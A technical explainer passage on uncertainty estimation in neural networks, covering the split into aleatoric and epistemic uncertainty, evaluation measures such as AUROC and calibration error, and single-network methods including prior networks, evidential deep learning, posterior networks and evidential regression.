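# Internal and external uncertainty estimation in a single neural network: components, costs and reliability

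## Two kinds of uncertainty and two places to estimate them

Uncertainty estimation for neural networks gives each prediction a number that indicates how likely the prediction is to be wrong, or how far it may lie from the true answer. A diagnostic system can use this number to pass a doubtful scan to a doctor, and a car can use it to warn its driver to take over in bad weather. The best-established methods compare predictions for the same input from several networks or several randomised runs of one network. Other methods need less computation because they get the estimate from one network in about one run. Some of these train the network to output its own uncertainty, while others leave the network unchanged and add a component that estimates it.

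A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which training sets by reducing the errors on examples with known answers. A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. A regressor predicts a quantity, such as the flow of a river. To make a prediction, the network passes the input through its layers once, from first to last, in what engineers call a forward pass. The main body of the network, the backbone, turns the input into a vector of numbers, its features, and a small output module, the head, reads the features and produces the answer. A classifier's head produces one raw score per class, a logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

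$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Users commonly read a classifier's outputs as class probabilities. A plain regressor outputs one number with no margin of error, though a designer can add a second output for the variance.

### Noise in the data, gaps in the model

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data of the same kind would not remove it. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit may have such low resolution that a 3 and an 8 look alike. Adding more blurred digits to the training set would not restore the missing detail, but a sharper picture would. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of uncertainty to noise from instruments, transmission and storage, and to class confusion, where the same input values occur with different labels. The noise may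 be equally strong everywhere or vary from input to input, and if it varies, a single error margin for the whole dataset is of little use.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that learned to tell cats from dogs and then receives a picture of a bird. Even if the picture is perfectly sharp, the prediction is uncertain because the bird is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlike those in the training data. Other sources listed by He and colleagues are an unsuitable architecture and weights that fall short of the best possible ones because there were too few examples or the training algorithm reached a poor solution.

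Gawlikowski and colleagues explain that the classifier is unlikely to split the bird evenly between cat and dog. The bird's features may fit "cat" badly and "dog" even worse, and since the probabilities must sum to one, most of the probability goes to "cat". *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) describes the opposite case, a photograph that contains both a cat and a dog. The classifier may well output 50/50 even though the photograph's features match both animals closely. Softmax entropy, the spread of the class probabilities, therefore reflects at best the aleatoric part of the uncertainty.

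Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty call for different remedies. In *CUPID*, a paper on an add-on uncertainty module, Xu and Fan (2026) give the example of screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. High aleatoric uncertainty may mean that the image is blurred, in which case the clinic can retake it. High epistemic uncertainty suggests a pattern of disease that the training data did not cover, and a specialist should look at it. The difference also matters in active learning, where an algorithm picks which examples people should label next. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn that picking by total uncertainty leads people to label inputs whose noise cannot be reduced.

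The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. Fakour and colleagues reproduce a diagram of two classes that overlap when a single measurement describes each example. Adding a second measurement separates the classes, so aleatoric uncertainty falls. It also spreads the same examples over a larger space with more empty regions, so epistemic uncertainty rises. For this reason, Gillis and Trappenberg call the division a modelling convention, not a property of the data. Surveys also disagree about which kind of uncertainty unfamiliar inputs such as the bird cause. Gawlikowski and colleagues count these inputs under model uncertainty and note that some researchers put them in a third category, distributional uncertainty. Fakour and colleagues list them among the sources of data uncertainty. Model uncertainty fits the definitions above better, since training on birds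 would remove the difficulty.

### Splitting the total

Bayesian statistics gives the two kinds a mathematical form. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $D$ for the training data, $x$ for a new input and $y$ for its answer. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and the posterior distribution $p(\theta \mid D)$ gives the plausibility of each. The predictive distribution averages over all of them:

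$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

The first factor represents aleatoric uncertainty, because the answer may still be uncertain even when the weights are fixed. The second represents epistemic uncertainty, because a broad posterior means that the data are not enough to determine which weights are right. As the amount of data grows without limit, the posterior narrows and the epistemic uncertainty vanishes.

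For a classifier, entropy measures the spread of a set of probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability, and one bit when two classes share it equally. Depeweg and colleagues applied a classical result of information theory to Bayesian neural networks in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017). The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two terms:

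$$\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p(y \mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\big[p(y \mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) justifies the aleatoric term by noting that fixing one set of weights removes the epistemic uncertainty, so the remaining entropy must be aleatoric. Because the right weights are unknown, the aleatoric term is the average of that entropy over the posterior. The epistemic term is the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which is how much knowing the right weights would reveal about the answer. It is large when the predictions of plausible networks differ.

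A toy case with two networks and two classes illustrates the split. The averaged prediction is 50/50 in every row, so the total uncertainty is always one bit.

| Network A | Network B | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 60/40 | 40/60 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

For a regressor that outputs a mean and a variance, variance replaces entropy. The aleatoric part is the average of the predicted variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of the predicted means. If two networks predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the aleatoric part is 1, the epistemic part is 4 and the total is 5.

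The integral has no exact solution for networks of practical size, so most methods replace it with an average over a few samples. A deep ensemble trains several networks, often five, from different random starting points and runs them all on the input. A Bayesian neural network keeps a distribution over its weights and draws a new set for each pass. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and runs it several times at test time, switching off random units in each pass. In all three, the computation per prediction grows with the number of samples. A single sample is not enough, because the average then equals the single prediction and the formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of exactly zero for every input.

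The split can also be criticized when samples are plentiful. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that it is widely used, but Gillis and Trappenberg report an objection, illustrated in the last row of the table, that mutual information stays low when the networks give diffuse but different answers. Gawlikowski and colleagues describe a more dangerous failure, in which every network in an ensemble puts high probability on the same wrong class for an unfamiliar input. Both terms are then small, and the input is treated as safe. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses mutual information because of its practical success and conceptual basis, but concedes that the two kinds of uncertainty often cannot be cleanly separated. Single-network methods therefore imitate, or compete with, an imperfect reference.

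### Inside the network or outside it

A method that runs one network once produces only one prediction, so it cannot estimate uncertainty from disagreement between predictions. Gawlikowski and colleagues sort such methods into two groups. Internal methods design and train the network itself to output its uncertainty, and this also affects its predictions. Many of them have the network output a distribution over possible class probabilities, often a Dirichlet distribution, instead of a single set of probabilities. External methods leave the network's predictions unchanged and add a component that estimates the uncertainty, such as a second network that predicts the first one's errors.

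Their table classifies methods by whether they can be applied to a network that is already trained (post-hoc) and whether they estimate uncertainty separately from the prediction. Internal methods meet neither criterion, and external methods meet both. An engineer therefore has to choose an internal method before training begins, but can attach several external ones to the same trained network without them interfering with each other. The journal version, *A survey of uncertainty in deep neural networks*, keeps both criteria and adds applications, including tumour segmentation for internal methods and the detection of eye disease for external ones.

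The two tests are clearer than the resulting classification of methods. Gawlikowski and colleagues class Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) as internal. DUQ learns a centre for each class and classifies an input by its distance from these centres. The internal label fits, because the distances replace the softmax and the training needs an extra penalty. They also class orthonormal certificates as internal. These are functions trained to be close to zero on the training data, so that a non-zero value marks an unfamiliar input. Yet the certificates can take the features of a finished network as input, leaving its weights and predictions unchanged. ODIN alters the input slightly and softens the softmax to make unfamiliar inputs stand out. Gawlikowski and colleagues count it as internal, but Gillis and Trappenberg list it among the scores that work on a fixed, trained model.

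Fakour and colleagues add a hybrid class for methods with both internal and external parts. Their example is Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which constrains the backbone during training and afterwards measures how dense the training data are around a new input in feature space. Their table lists the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) as external. This seems to conflict with the definition, because SNGP constrains every layer of the backbone during training and also replaces the final layer.

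Xu and Fan instead distinguish model-preserving methods, which do not alter or retrain the base model, from model-redefining methods, which do. Ensembles, Bayesian networks and Dirichlet-based networks are model-redefining. Monte Carlo dropout counts as model-preserving, although it needs many passes and its averaged prediction can differ from that of the ordinary network. An engineer can therefore use the distinction to see whether a method requires retraining, but not how much computation a prediction takes. He et al. object to sorting methods by architecture because, they argue, it hides which kind of uncertainty a method addresses.

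A method can be classified more reliably by three properties than by its label: whether it changes how the weights are trained, whether it changes the predictions, and what extra work it does at test time. A method that changes training does not suit a network that somebody else has already trained. If a method changes the predictions, their accuracy needs to be checked again. Extra work at test time adds to the computation needed for each prediction.

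| Method | Are the weights trained differently? | Do the predictions change? | What extra runs at test time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | No | No | Almost nothing |
| Orthonormal certificates on a finished network | No | No | The certificate functions |
| ODIN | No | No | A gradient calculation and a second pass on the altered input |
| DUQ | Yes | Yes | Distances to the class centres, in place of the softmax |
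| SNGP | Yes | Yes | A variance calculation in the last layer |
| DDU | Yes | Yes, compared with ordinary training | A density calculation on the features |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Only if the network lacks dropout layers | Yes, through averaging | Several full passes |

### How researchers score an estimate

Researchers cannot observe the true uncertainty of a prediction, so they test whether an estimate is good for a particular job. Disagreement among people could serve as the true value, but Gawlikowski and colleagues ask how many people would be needed and how to choose them.

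One such task is OOD detection. The experimenter mixes ordinary test inputs with inputs from a different dataset and checks whether the uncertainty score is higher for the latter. A common pair is CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Detection is harder when CIFAR-100 replaces SVHN, because its photographs are similar to those in CIFAR-10 but show other objects. The task mainly tests epistemic uncertainty.

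Error ranking, which also uses familiar inputs, measures whether wrong predictions receive higher uncertainty than correct ones. Both kinds of uncertainty can help, since a network makes mistakes on blurred digits as well as unfamiliar ones. A good ranking allows selective prediction, in which the system answers low-uncertainty cases and passes the rest to a person.

The usual score for both tasks is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of positive cases (foreign inputs, or errors) that the score catches against the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags. The area under it equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change it.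 It also doesn't account for how rare positive cases are. If one input in a hundred is foreign, and a detector catches 90% of foreign inputs but wrongly flags 10% of ordinary ones, only about one in twelve flagged inputs is foreign. Gawlikowski and colleagues add that a threshold chosen on one test set can fail when the inputs shift.

Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. Of all the predictions that a calibrated classifier makes with 70% confidence, 30% should be wrong. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $b$ by the number $n_b$ of predictions in it:

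$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\big|$$

Measured calibration depends somewhat on how one chooses the bins. Good calibration does not imply good ranking. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence for every input is perfectly calibrated but has an error-ranking AUROC of 0.5.

Calibration does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty either. Gawlikowski and colleagues describe an overfitted classifier that assigns every test input to class A with probability 1, although half of them belong to class B. Recalibration after training can lower that probability to 0.5. The stated confidence is then correct, but a reader could mistake the model's failure for ambiguity in the data. The correction also holds only for inputs like those used to fit it, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a recalibrated network can still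 be confidently wrong when the data distribution shifts.

A method that gives separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates can also be tested for disentanglement, which means that each estimate responds only to its own kind of uncertainty. Randomly mislabeling some of the training data should raise only the aleatoric estimate, and withholding part of the data should raise only the epistemic one.

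## Networks that output a distribution instead of a single answer

A single network can express uncertainty in one forward pass if its output describes a distribution over possible answers. A classifier's softmax and a regressor's variance output do this for noise in the data. To cover ignorance as well, researchers have the network output a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over the class probabilities or, in regression, over the mean and variance of the answer.

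### Outputs that capture only noise

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose that many training examples look alike and that a share $q_k$ of them has the label $k$. Their average loss is

$$-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k = H(q) + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are equal. $H(q)$ is the entropy of the labels, which the network cannot change, so the loss is lowest when $p = q$. If half of the digits with a certain blurred shape are 3s and half are 8s, the best output is 50/50. At this optimum, softmax entropy equals the entropy of the labels, which makes it an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. (Entropies in this section use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, about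 1.44 bits.) Real networks only approximate this optimum. Gawlikowski and colleagues note that deeper networks tend to give the top class too much probability, and their entropy then understates aleatoric uncertainty.

A regressor can estimate noise with a variance head, a second output $\sigma^2$ beside the predicted mean $\mu$. No training example comes with a correct variance, so the loss has to teach it indirectly. The usual choice is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood:

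$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The first term penalises a large variance. The second penalises the squared error, but less so when the variance is large. Setting the derivative to zero shows where the two balance:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma^2 = (y-\mu)^2$$

For a group of similar examples, the same calculation gives the average of their squared errors. Leaving out the constant, an error of 3 gives a loss of 4.5 when the predicted variance is 1, 1.6 when it is 9 and 2.3 when it is 100.

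The predicted variance equals the noise variance only where the predicted mean is right. If the mean is off by 2 and the noise has a variance of 1, the loss is lowest at a predicted variance of $1 + 2^2 = 5$. A network that memorises its training data predicts too little variance for new examples, because its predicted variance shrinks towards zero along with its training errors. The predicted variance also affects how the network learns the mean. The gradient of the loss with respect to the mean is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$, so examples with a high predicted variance count for less.

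*Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) notes that a model trained this way captures aleatoric uncertainty but does not estimate its epistemic uncertainty. The same is true of softmax entropy. Both losses depend only on the training examples, and neither determines the output for an input unlike any of them.

### Confidence far from the training data

In many networks, confidence even grows as inputs become less like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. Multiplying an input by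 ever larger numbers moves it outwards along a straight line until it enters a region it never leaves. Every logit then changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the highest logit and the others grows without limit unless two classes have exactly the same rate. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the top class a probability of 88%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

The theorem covers almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical linear parts within a region. Dividing all logits by a fixed number, a common way to soften overconfident outputs, only moves the effect farther from the data. The raw output of a variance head on the same kind of network also changes at a constant rate far from the data, and an exponential function turns this into a variance that either grows exponentially or shrinks towards zero. Which of these happens depends on weights that training adjusted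 for other inputs. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) note in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that whether an uncertainty estimate rises on shifted data generally depends on the method, since most methods are calibrated only for data like those in training.

Hein and colleagues caution that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values lie in a fixed range and an image cannot move infinitely far away. But networks can be overconfident on images too. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) gradually rotated a handwritten 1 and passed it to a small softmax classifier. The classifier labelled it a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, both with quite high probability.

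One remedy is to show the network strange inputs during training. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and added a loss that pushes the probabilities on them towards uniform. They also searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the point where the network was most confident and trained on that point. This lowers the confidence on strange inputs, but one set of class probabilities cannot show why the network is uncertain. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, object that with methods of this type a flat output can mean either that the classes overlap or that the input lies far from the training data.

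### From logits to a Dirichlet distribution

A second-order distribution makes room for it. With three classes, every possible set of class probabilities is a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty about one class, and the centre stands for equal probabilities. An ordinary classifier outputs one point. A Dirichlet network outputs a distribution over the whole triangle, which can be narrow or wide around any point. The Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter per class, the concentration $\alpha_k$, and its density at the point $p$ is

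$$\text{Dir}(p \mid \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_k \Gamma(\alpha_k)} \prod_k p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_k \alpha_k$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Each concentration works like a count of observations of its class, so the total $\alpha_0$ indicates how much evidence stands behind the prediction.

The network computes its logits $z_k$ as usual, and a function converts them into positive concentrations $\alpha_k$. Malinin and Gales use the exponential, $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$. Sensoy and colleagues apply a ReLU to obtain non-negative evidence $e_k$ and set $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$, so an input without evidence gets a concentration of 1 for every class. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) lists the exponential and softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, as the other common choices for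 producing the evidence.

The predicted probability of each class is the mean of the Dirichlet distribution:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}$$

If the concentrations are the exponentials of the logits, the mean of the Dirichlet is exactly the softmax. Any softmax classifier is therefore a Dirichlet network whose total evidence $\alpha_0$, the sum of the concentrations, has no meaning. Adding the same constant to all logits multiplies every concentration by the same factor and leaves the mean unchanged. Cross-entropy depends only on the mean, so ordinary training does not determine $\alpha_0$. Making $\alpha_0$ meaningful depends more on changing the loss than on changing the architecture.

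Several uncertainty measures follow directly from the concentrations. With $K$ classes, the vacuity $K/\alpha_0$ measures the lack of evidence. It equals 1 when there is none and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. The split of total entropy into expected entropy and mutual information also applies, with the Dirichlet distribution in place of the collection of plausible networks. No sampling is necessary, because the expected entropy has an exact formula:

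$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big] = \sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\Big[\psi(\alpha_0 + 1) - \psi(\alpha_k + 1)\Big]$$

The mutual information is the entropy of the mean, $H(\hat p)$, minus the expected entropy. The digamma function $\psi$ is the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$. When the concentrations are whole numbers, the difference in brackets is the sum $1/(\alpha_k+1) + \dots + 1/\alpha_0$. With concentrations (1, 1, 1), this is 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833 for each class, so the expected entropy is also 0.833. The entropy of the mean is $\ln 3 = 1.099$, so the mutual information is 0.265.

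| Concentrations | Meaning | Mean prediction | Vacuity | Total entropy | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | No evidence | 33/33/33% | 1.0 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |
| (10, 10, 10) | Much evidence, evenly divided | 33/33/33% | 0.1 | 1.099 | 1.066 | 0.033 |
| (28, 1, 1) | Much evidence for one class | 93/3/3% | 0.1 | 0.291 | 0.263 | 0.028 |

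An ordinary classifier would give the same output in the first two rows. The Dirichlet network distinguishes them because the mutual information is eight times as high without evidence as with it. But even with no evidence, the formula attributes three quarters of the entropy to noise, because most points in the triangle are themselves fairly uncertain predictions. The measures are therefore more useful for comparing inputs than for quantifying noise and ignorance.

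Sensoy and colleagues take vacuity from subjective logic, a theory of reasoning in which an opinion assigns some belief to each answer and keeps a remainder for "I do not know". The belief in class $k$ is $(\alpha_k - 1)/\alpha_0$, and the remainder is the vacuity. In the last row of the table, the first class has a belief of 0.9 and the remainder is 0.1. Spreading the remainder evenly over the three classes gives the first class 0.933, its mean under the Dirichlet distribution. Vacuity depends only on the amount of evidence, not on whether the evidence conflicts. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, describe a separate measure of conflict, called dissonance, which they regard as a mixture of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

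### Prior networks and the direction of the KL divergence

Training a Dirichlet network is difficult because the data contain no correct Dirichlet distributions. Each example has only one label, a single draw from the class probabilities, which does not directly show how uncertain those probabilities are. Malinin and Gales solved this problem in their prior networks by choosing the targets themselves. For a training example, the target is a sharp Dirichlet distribution near the corner of the correct class. For an out-of-distribution example, it is the flat distribution (1, 1, 1). The loss is the sum of the KL divergences between the targets and the network's outputs.

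Malinin and Gales wanted one network to behave like an ensemble whose members agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The network should output a sharp distribution in a corner of the probability simplex when it is confident, a sharp distribution in the centre when classes overlap, and a flat distribution when the input is unfamiliar. They call the uncertainty in the last case distributional uncertainty and treat it as a separate category. Their network does not represent uncertainty about its weights, because it has only one set of them.

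The method requires unfamiliar examples during training. For handwritten digits, Malinin and Gales generated these examples with a simple statistical model of the digits. They spread the model's random inputs more widely than normal so that the results fell at the edge of the training data. For the CIFAR-10 network, they used photographs from CIFAR-100. The engineer also has to choose how sharp the targets for familiar inputs should be, because the network doesn't learn their total concentration (100 or 1,000, for example) from the data.

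The original loss can make noisy familiar data look more unfamiliar than a truly foreign input, a flaw that the same two researchers analysed a year later. The KL divergence is not symmetric, and the 2018 version used the forward direction, $\text{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{output})$, which heavily penalises an output that has little density where the target has much. If a certain kind of input has the first label half of the time and the second label the other half, the targets with typical settings are (101, 1, 1) and (1, 101, 1). On average, the network has to match a mixture with peaks in two corners. A Dirichlet distribution that covers both corners has very small concentrations, and the best fit is about (0.28, 0.28, 0.17). These concentrations total about 0.7, compared with 3 for the flat distribution that represents complete ignorance, and the mutual information is about 0.6,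 compared with 0.265 for the flat distribution.

Malinin and Gales (2019) showed in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* that swapping the two arguments of the KL divergence removes the problem. With $\text{KL}(\text{output} \,\|\, \text{target})$, the conflicting targets combine into a single Dirichlet distribution whose concentrations are the averages of the original concentrations. In the example this is (51, 51, 1), which has the desired 50/50 split between the first two classes and a total of 103. The mutual information falls to about 0.01.

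Their experiments fit this analysis. On artificial data with three overlapping classes, the forward version gave higher mutual information along the class boundaries than outside the training data, while the reverse version gave low values within the training data and high values outside it. The forward version also had a higher error rate on CIFAR-10, at 14.7% against 7.5%. There were already signs of the problem in the 2018 paper, where Malinin and Gales added strong noise to the digits. Mutual information then distinguished the digits from foreign characters with an AUROC of only 0.22, meaning that it usually ranked the digits as less familiar. Differential entropy, which measures the spread of the Dirichlet distribution, still reached 0.998. It is highest for a flat distribution, so a distribution with its mass concentrated in the corners does not score as unfamiliar.

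The forward direction remains reasonable if the true target distribution, or samples from it, are available for every input. An ensemble can supply such samples because each member outputs a set of class probabilities. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) extends prior networks to regression and uses an ensemble in this way to try to keep the ensemble's accuracy and uncertainty estimates in a single model. The ensemble's extra computation is then needed only during training.

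### Evidential deep learning

Sensoy and colleagues wanted to do without unfamiliar training examples. Their network outputs evidence for each class, and the loss averages an ordinary classification loss over the Dirichlet distribution. They tried three versions. Two are based on the logarithm of the probability, and these produced excessive evidence and less stable results. The third, which they chose, is based on the squared difference between the class probabilities and the label. With $y_k = 1$ for the correct class and 0 for the others, its average has a simple form:

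$$L = \sum_k \left[(y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{\alpha_0 + 1}\right]$$

The first part of the loss is the error of the mean prediction. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which falls as the total evidence rises. Concentrations of (28, 1, 1) give a loss of 0.01 if the first class is correct and 1.81 if the second is. Concentrations of (1, 1, 1), which represent no evidence, give a loss of 0.83 whichever class is correct. Evidence for the correct class therefore reduces the loss, and giving no evidence produces a lower loss than giving strong evidence for the wrong class.

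This loss alone can still leave evidence for wrong classes in place, as long as the correct class has more. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a large circle in a picture of a digit. The circle is good evidence for a 0, but some 6s contain one too. If such 6s are rare, reducing the evidence that the circle provides may cost more on the 0s than it saves on the 6s. They therefore added a penalty on misleading evidence:

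$$\lambda_t\, \text{KL}\big[\text{Dir}(\tilde\alpha) \,\|\, \text{Dir}(1, \dots, 1)\big]$$

Here $\tilde\alpha$ is a copy of the concentrations with the correct class's value reset to 1, so only evidence for wrong classes counts. For (28, 1, 1), the divergence is zero if the first class is correct and 4.1 if it is not. The weight $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data. Without this gradual increase, the network might settle on a uniform distribution for examples it could later have learned to classify.

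The penalty also affects inputs that are ambiguous but familiar. An output of (10, 10, 10) has a divergence of 2.2 whichever class is correct, because two thirds of its evidence always counts as misleading. Training therefore reduces the evidence where classes overlap, so vacuity rises there along with the noise. Pandey and colleagues describe the high epistemic uncertainty at class boundaries as intentional, since it helps to avoid confident errors. However, it also makes the two kinds of uncertainty harder to separate.

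For unfamiliar inputs, the design relies on evidence coming from learned patterns, so a picture that contains none of them should produce little evidence for any class. In the rotated-digit test, the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. However, no term in the loss enforces this behaviour, and researchers disagree about whether training on ordinary labels can produce it reliably. Pandey and colleagues also found that an example with zero evidence for every class produces a gradient of zero during training, so the network learns nothing from it.

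### Posterior networks

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) raised two main objections to prior networks in *Posterior Network*. First, any set of unfamiliar training examples covers only a tiny part of what a network might encounter. Second, nothing limits the concentrations for inputs outside both the ordinary and the unfamiliar training data, so the total evidence implied by the network's output can far exceed its number of training examples. In their test, a prior network trained with random noise as its unfamiliar data failed to assign high uncertainty to the empty regions of its feature space.

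Their posterior network, or PostNet, calculates the evidence from the density of the training data. An encoder, which is an ordinary network without its final layer, first maps the input $x$ to a short vector of features $z$. For each class, a second component then estimates how densely the training examples of that class lie around $z$. This component is a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible functions that reshapes a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, into a complicated one while keeping its density easy to calculate. With $N_c$ training examples in class $c$, the concentration is

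$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c \cdot p(z \mid c)$$

The product acts as a count of the training examples that support class $c$ at this point. Suppose each of three classes has 1,000 examples. If the densities at $z$ are 0.027, 0 and 0, the concentrations are (28, 1, 1). If all three densities are 0.009, as in a region where the classes overlap, the concentrations are (10, 10, 10). Far from the training data, the densities approach zero and the concentrations approach (1, 1, 1).

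The fall in evidence is guaranteed because a probability density must integrate to one. The evidence for a class, added up over the whole feature space, therefore equals the number of its training examples. Charpentier and colleagues call this fixed total a certainty budget. High evidence in one region leaves less for the others, so the network can learn to assign low evidence to empty regions without seeing any unfamiliar examples.

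The loss is the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, which equals $\psi(\alpha_0) - \psi(\alpha_y)$ for the correct class $y$, minus a small multiple of the distribution's entropy. The entropy term discourages needlessly sharp outputs. The encoder and the flows are usually trained together, but Charpentier and colleagues also tried training only the flows on top of an encoder already trained on the task, which makes the method similar to external methods.

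The budget applies to the features, not the inputs. If the encoder maps an unfamiliar picture to a region with many training examples, the picture receives as much evidence as they do. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the encoder separates unfamiliar pictures from the training examples.

| Recipe | What training aims at | Unfamiliar training examples | What should lower the evidence for a strange input |
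|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network | Dirichlet targets that the engineer sets | Needed | Similarity to the unfamiliar examples |
| Evidential deep learning | Low expected error and no evidence for wrong classes | Not needed | Absence of learned patterns |
| Posterior network | Low expected cross-entropy, with evidence tied to density | Not needed | Low density of training data in feature space |

Gao and colleagues point out that evidential deep learning, despite its name, could count as a type of posterior network, because its concentrations describe the state after the evidence has arrived. The last two methods are more practical because they don't need unfamiliar data for training, but that has not made them dependable. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which both did worse than an ordinary single network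 at deciding which predictions to withhold.

### Evidential regression

Amini and colleagues applied the evidential idea to regression. Their starting point is the variance head, which treats the answer as a draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. In deep evidential regression the network does not output these two numbers. It outputs a distribution over them, the Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution:

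$$y \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2), \qquad \mu \sim \mathcal{N}(\gamma, \sigma^2/\nu), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha, \beta)$$

As *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021) notes, the number of outputs for a single quantity rises from one to four. The first, $\gamma$, is the predicted value. The second, $\nu$, acts as the number of imagined observations behind that value. The other two, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, describe what the network has learned about the noise, and this $\alpha$ has no connection with the concentrations of a Dirichlet distribution. A softplus function keeps $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ positive, and adding 1 keeps $\alpha$ above 1, as the formulas require. The prediction and both uncertainties then follow in one pass:

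$$\text{prediction} = \gamma, \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \text{Var}[\mu] = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The epistemic variance equals the aleatoric variance divided by $\nu$, just as the error of an average shrinks with the number of measurements. With $\gamma = 12$, $\nu = 0.25$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 2$, the network predicts 12 with an aleatoric variance of 1 and an epistemic variance of 4. The earlier pair of networks, which predicted 10 and 14, gave the same mean and the same two variances.

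The loss has two parts. Averaging over all possible means and variances turns the predicted distribution of the answer into a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve with heavier tails. The first part of the loss is the negative logarithm of its density at the true answer. The second part is a penalty on evidence that accompanies errors:

$$L = -\ln \text{St}\!\left(y;\ \gamma,\ \frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha},\ 2\alpha\right) + \lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$$

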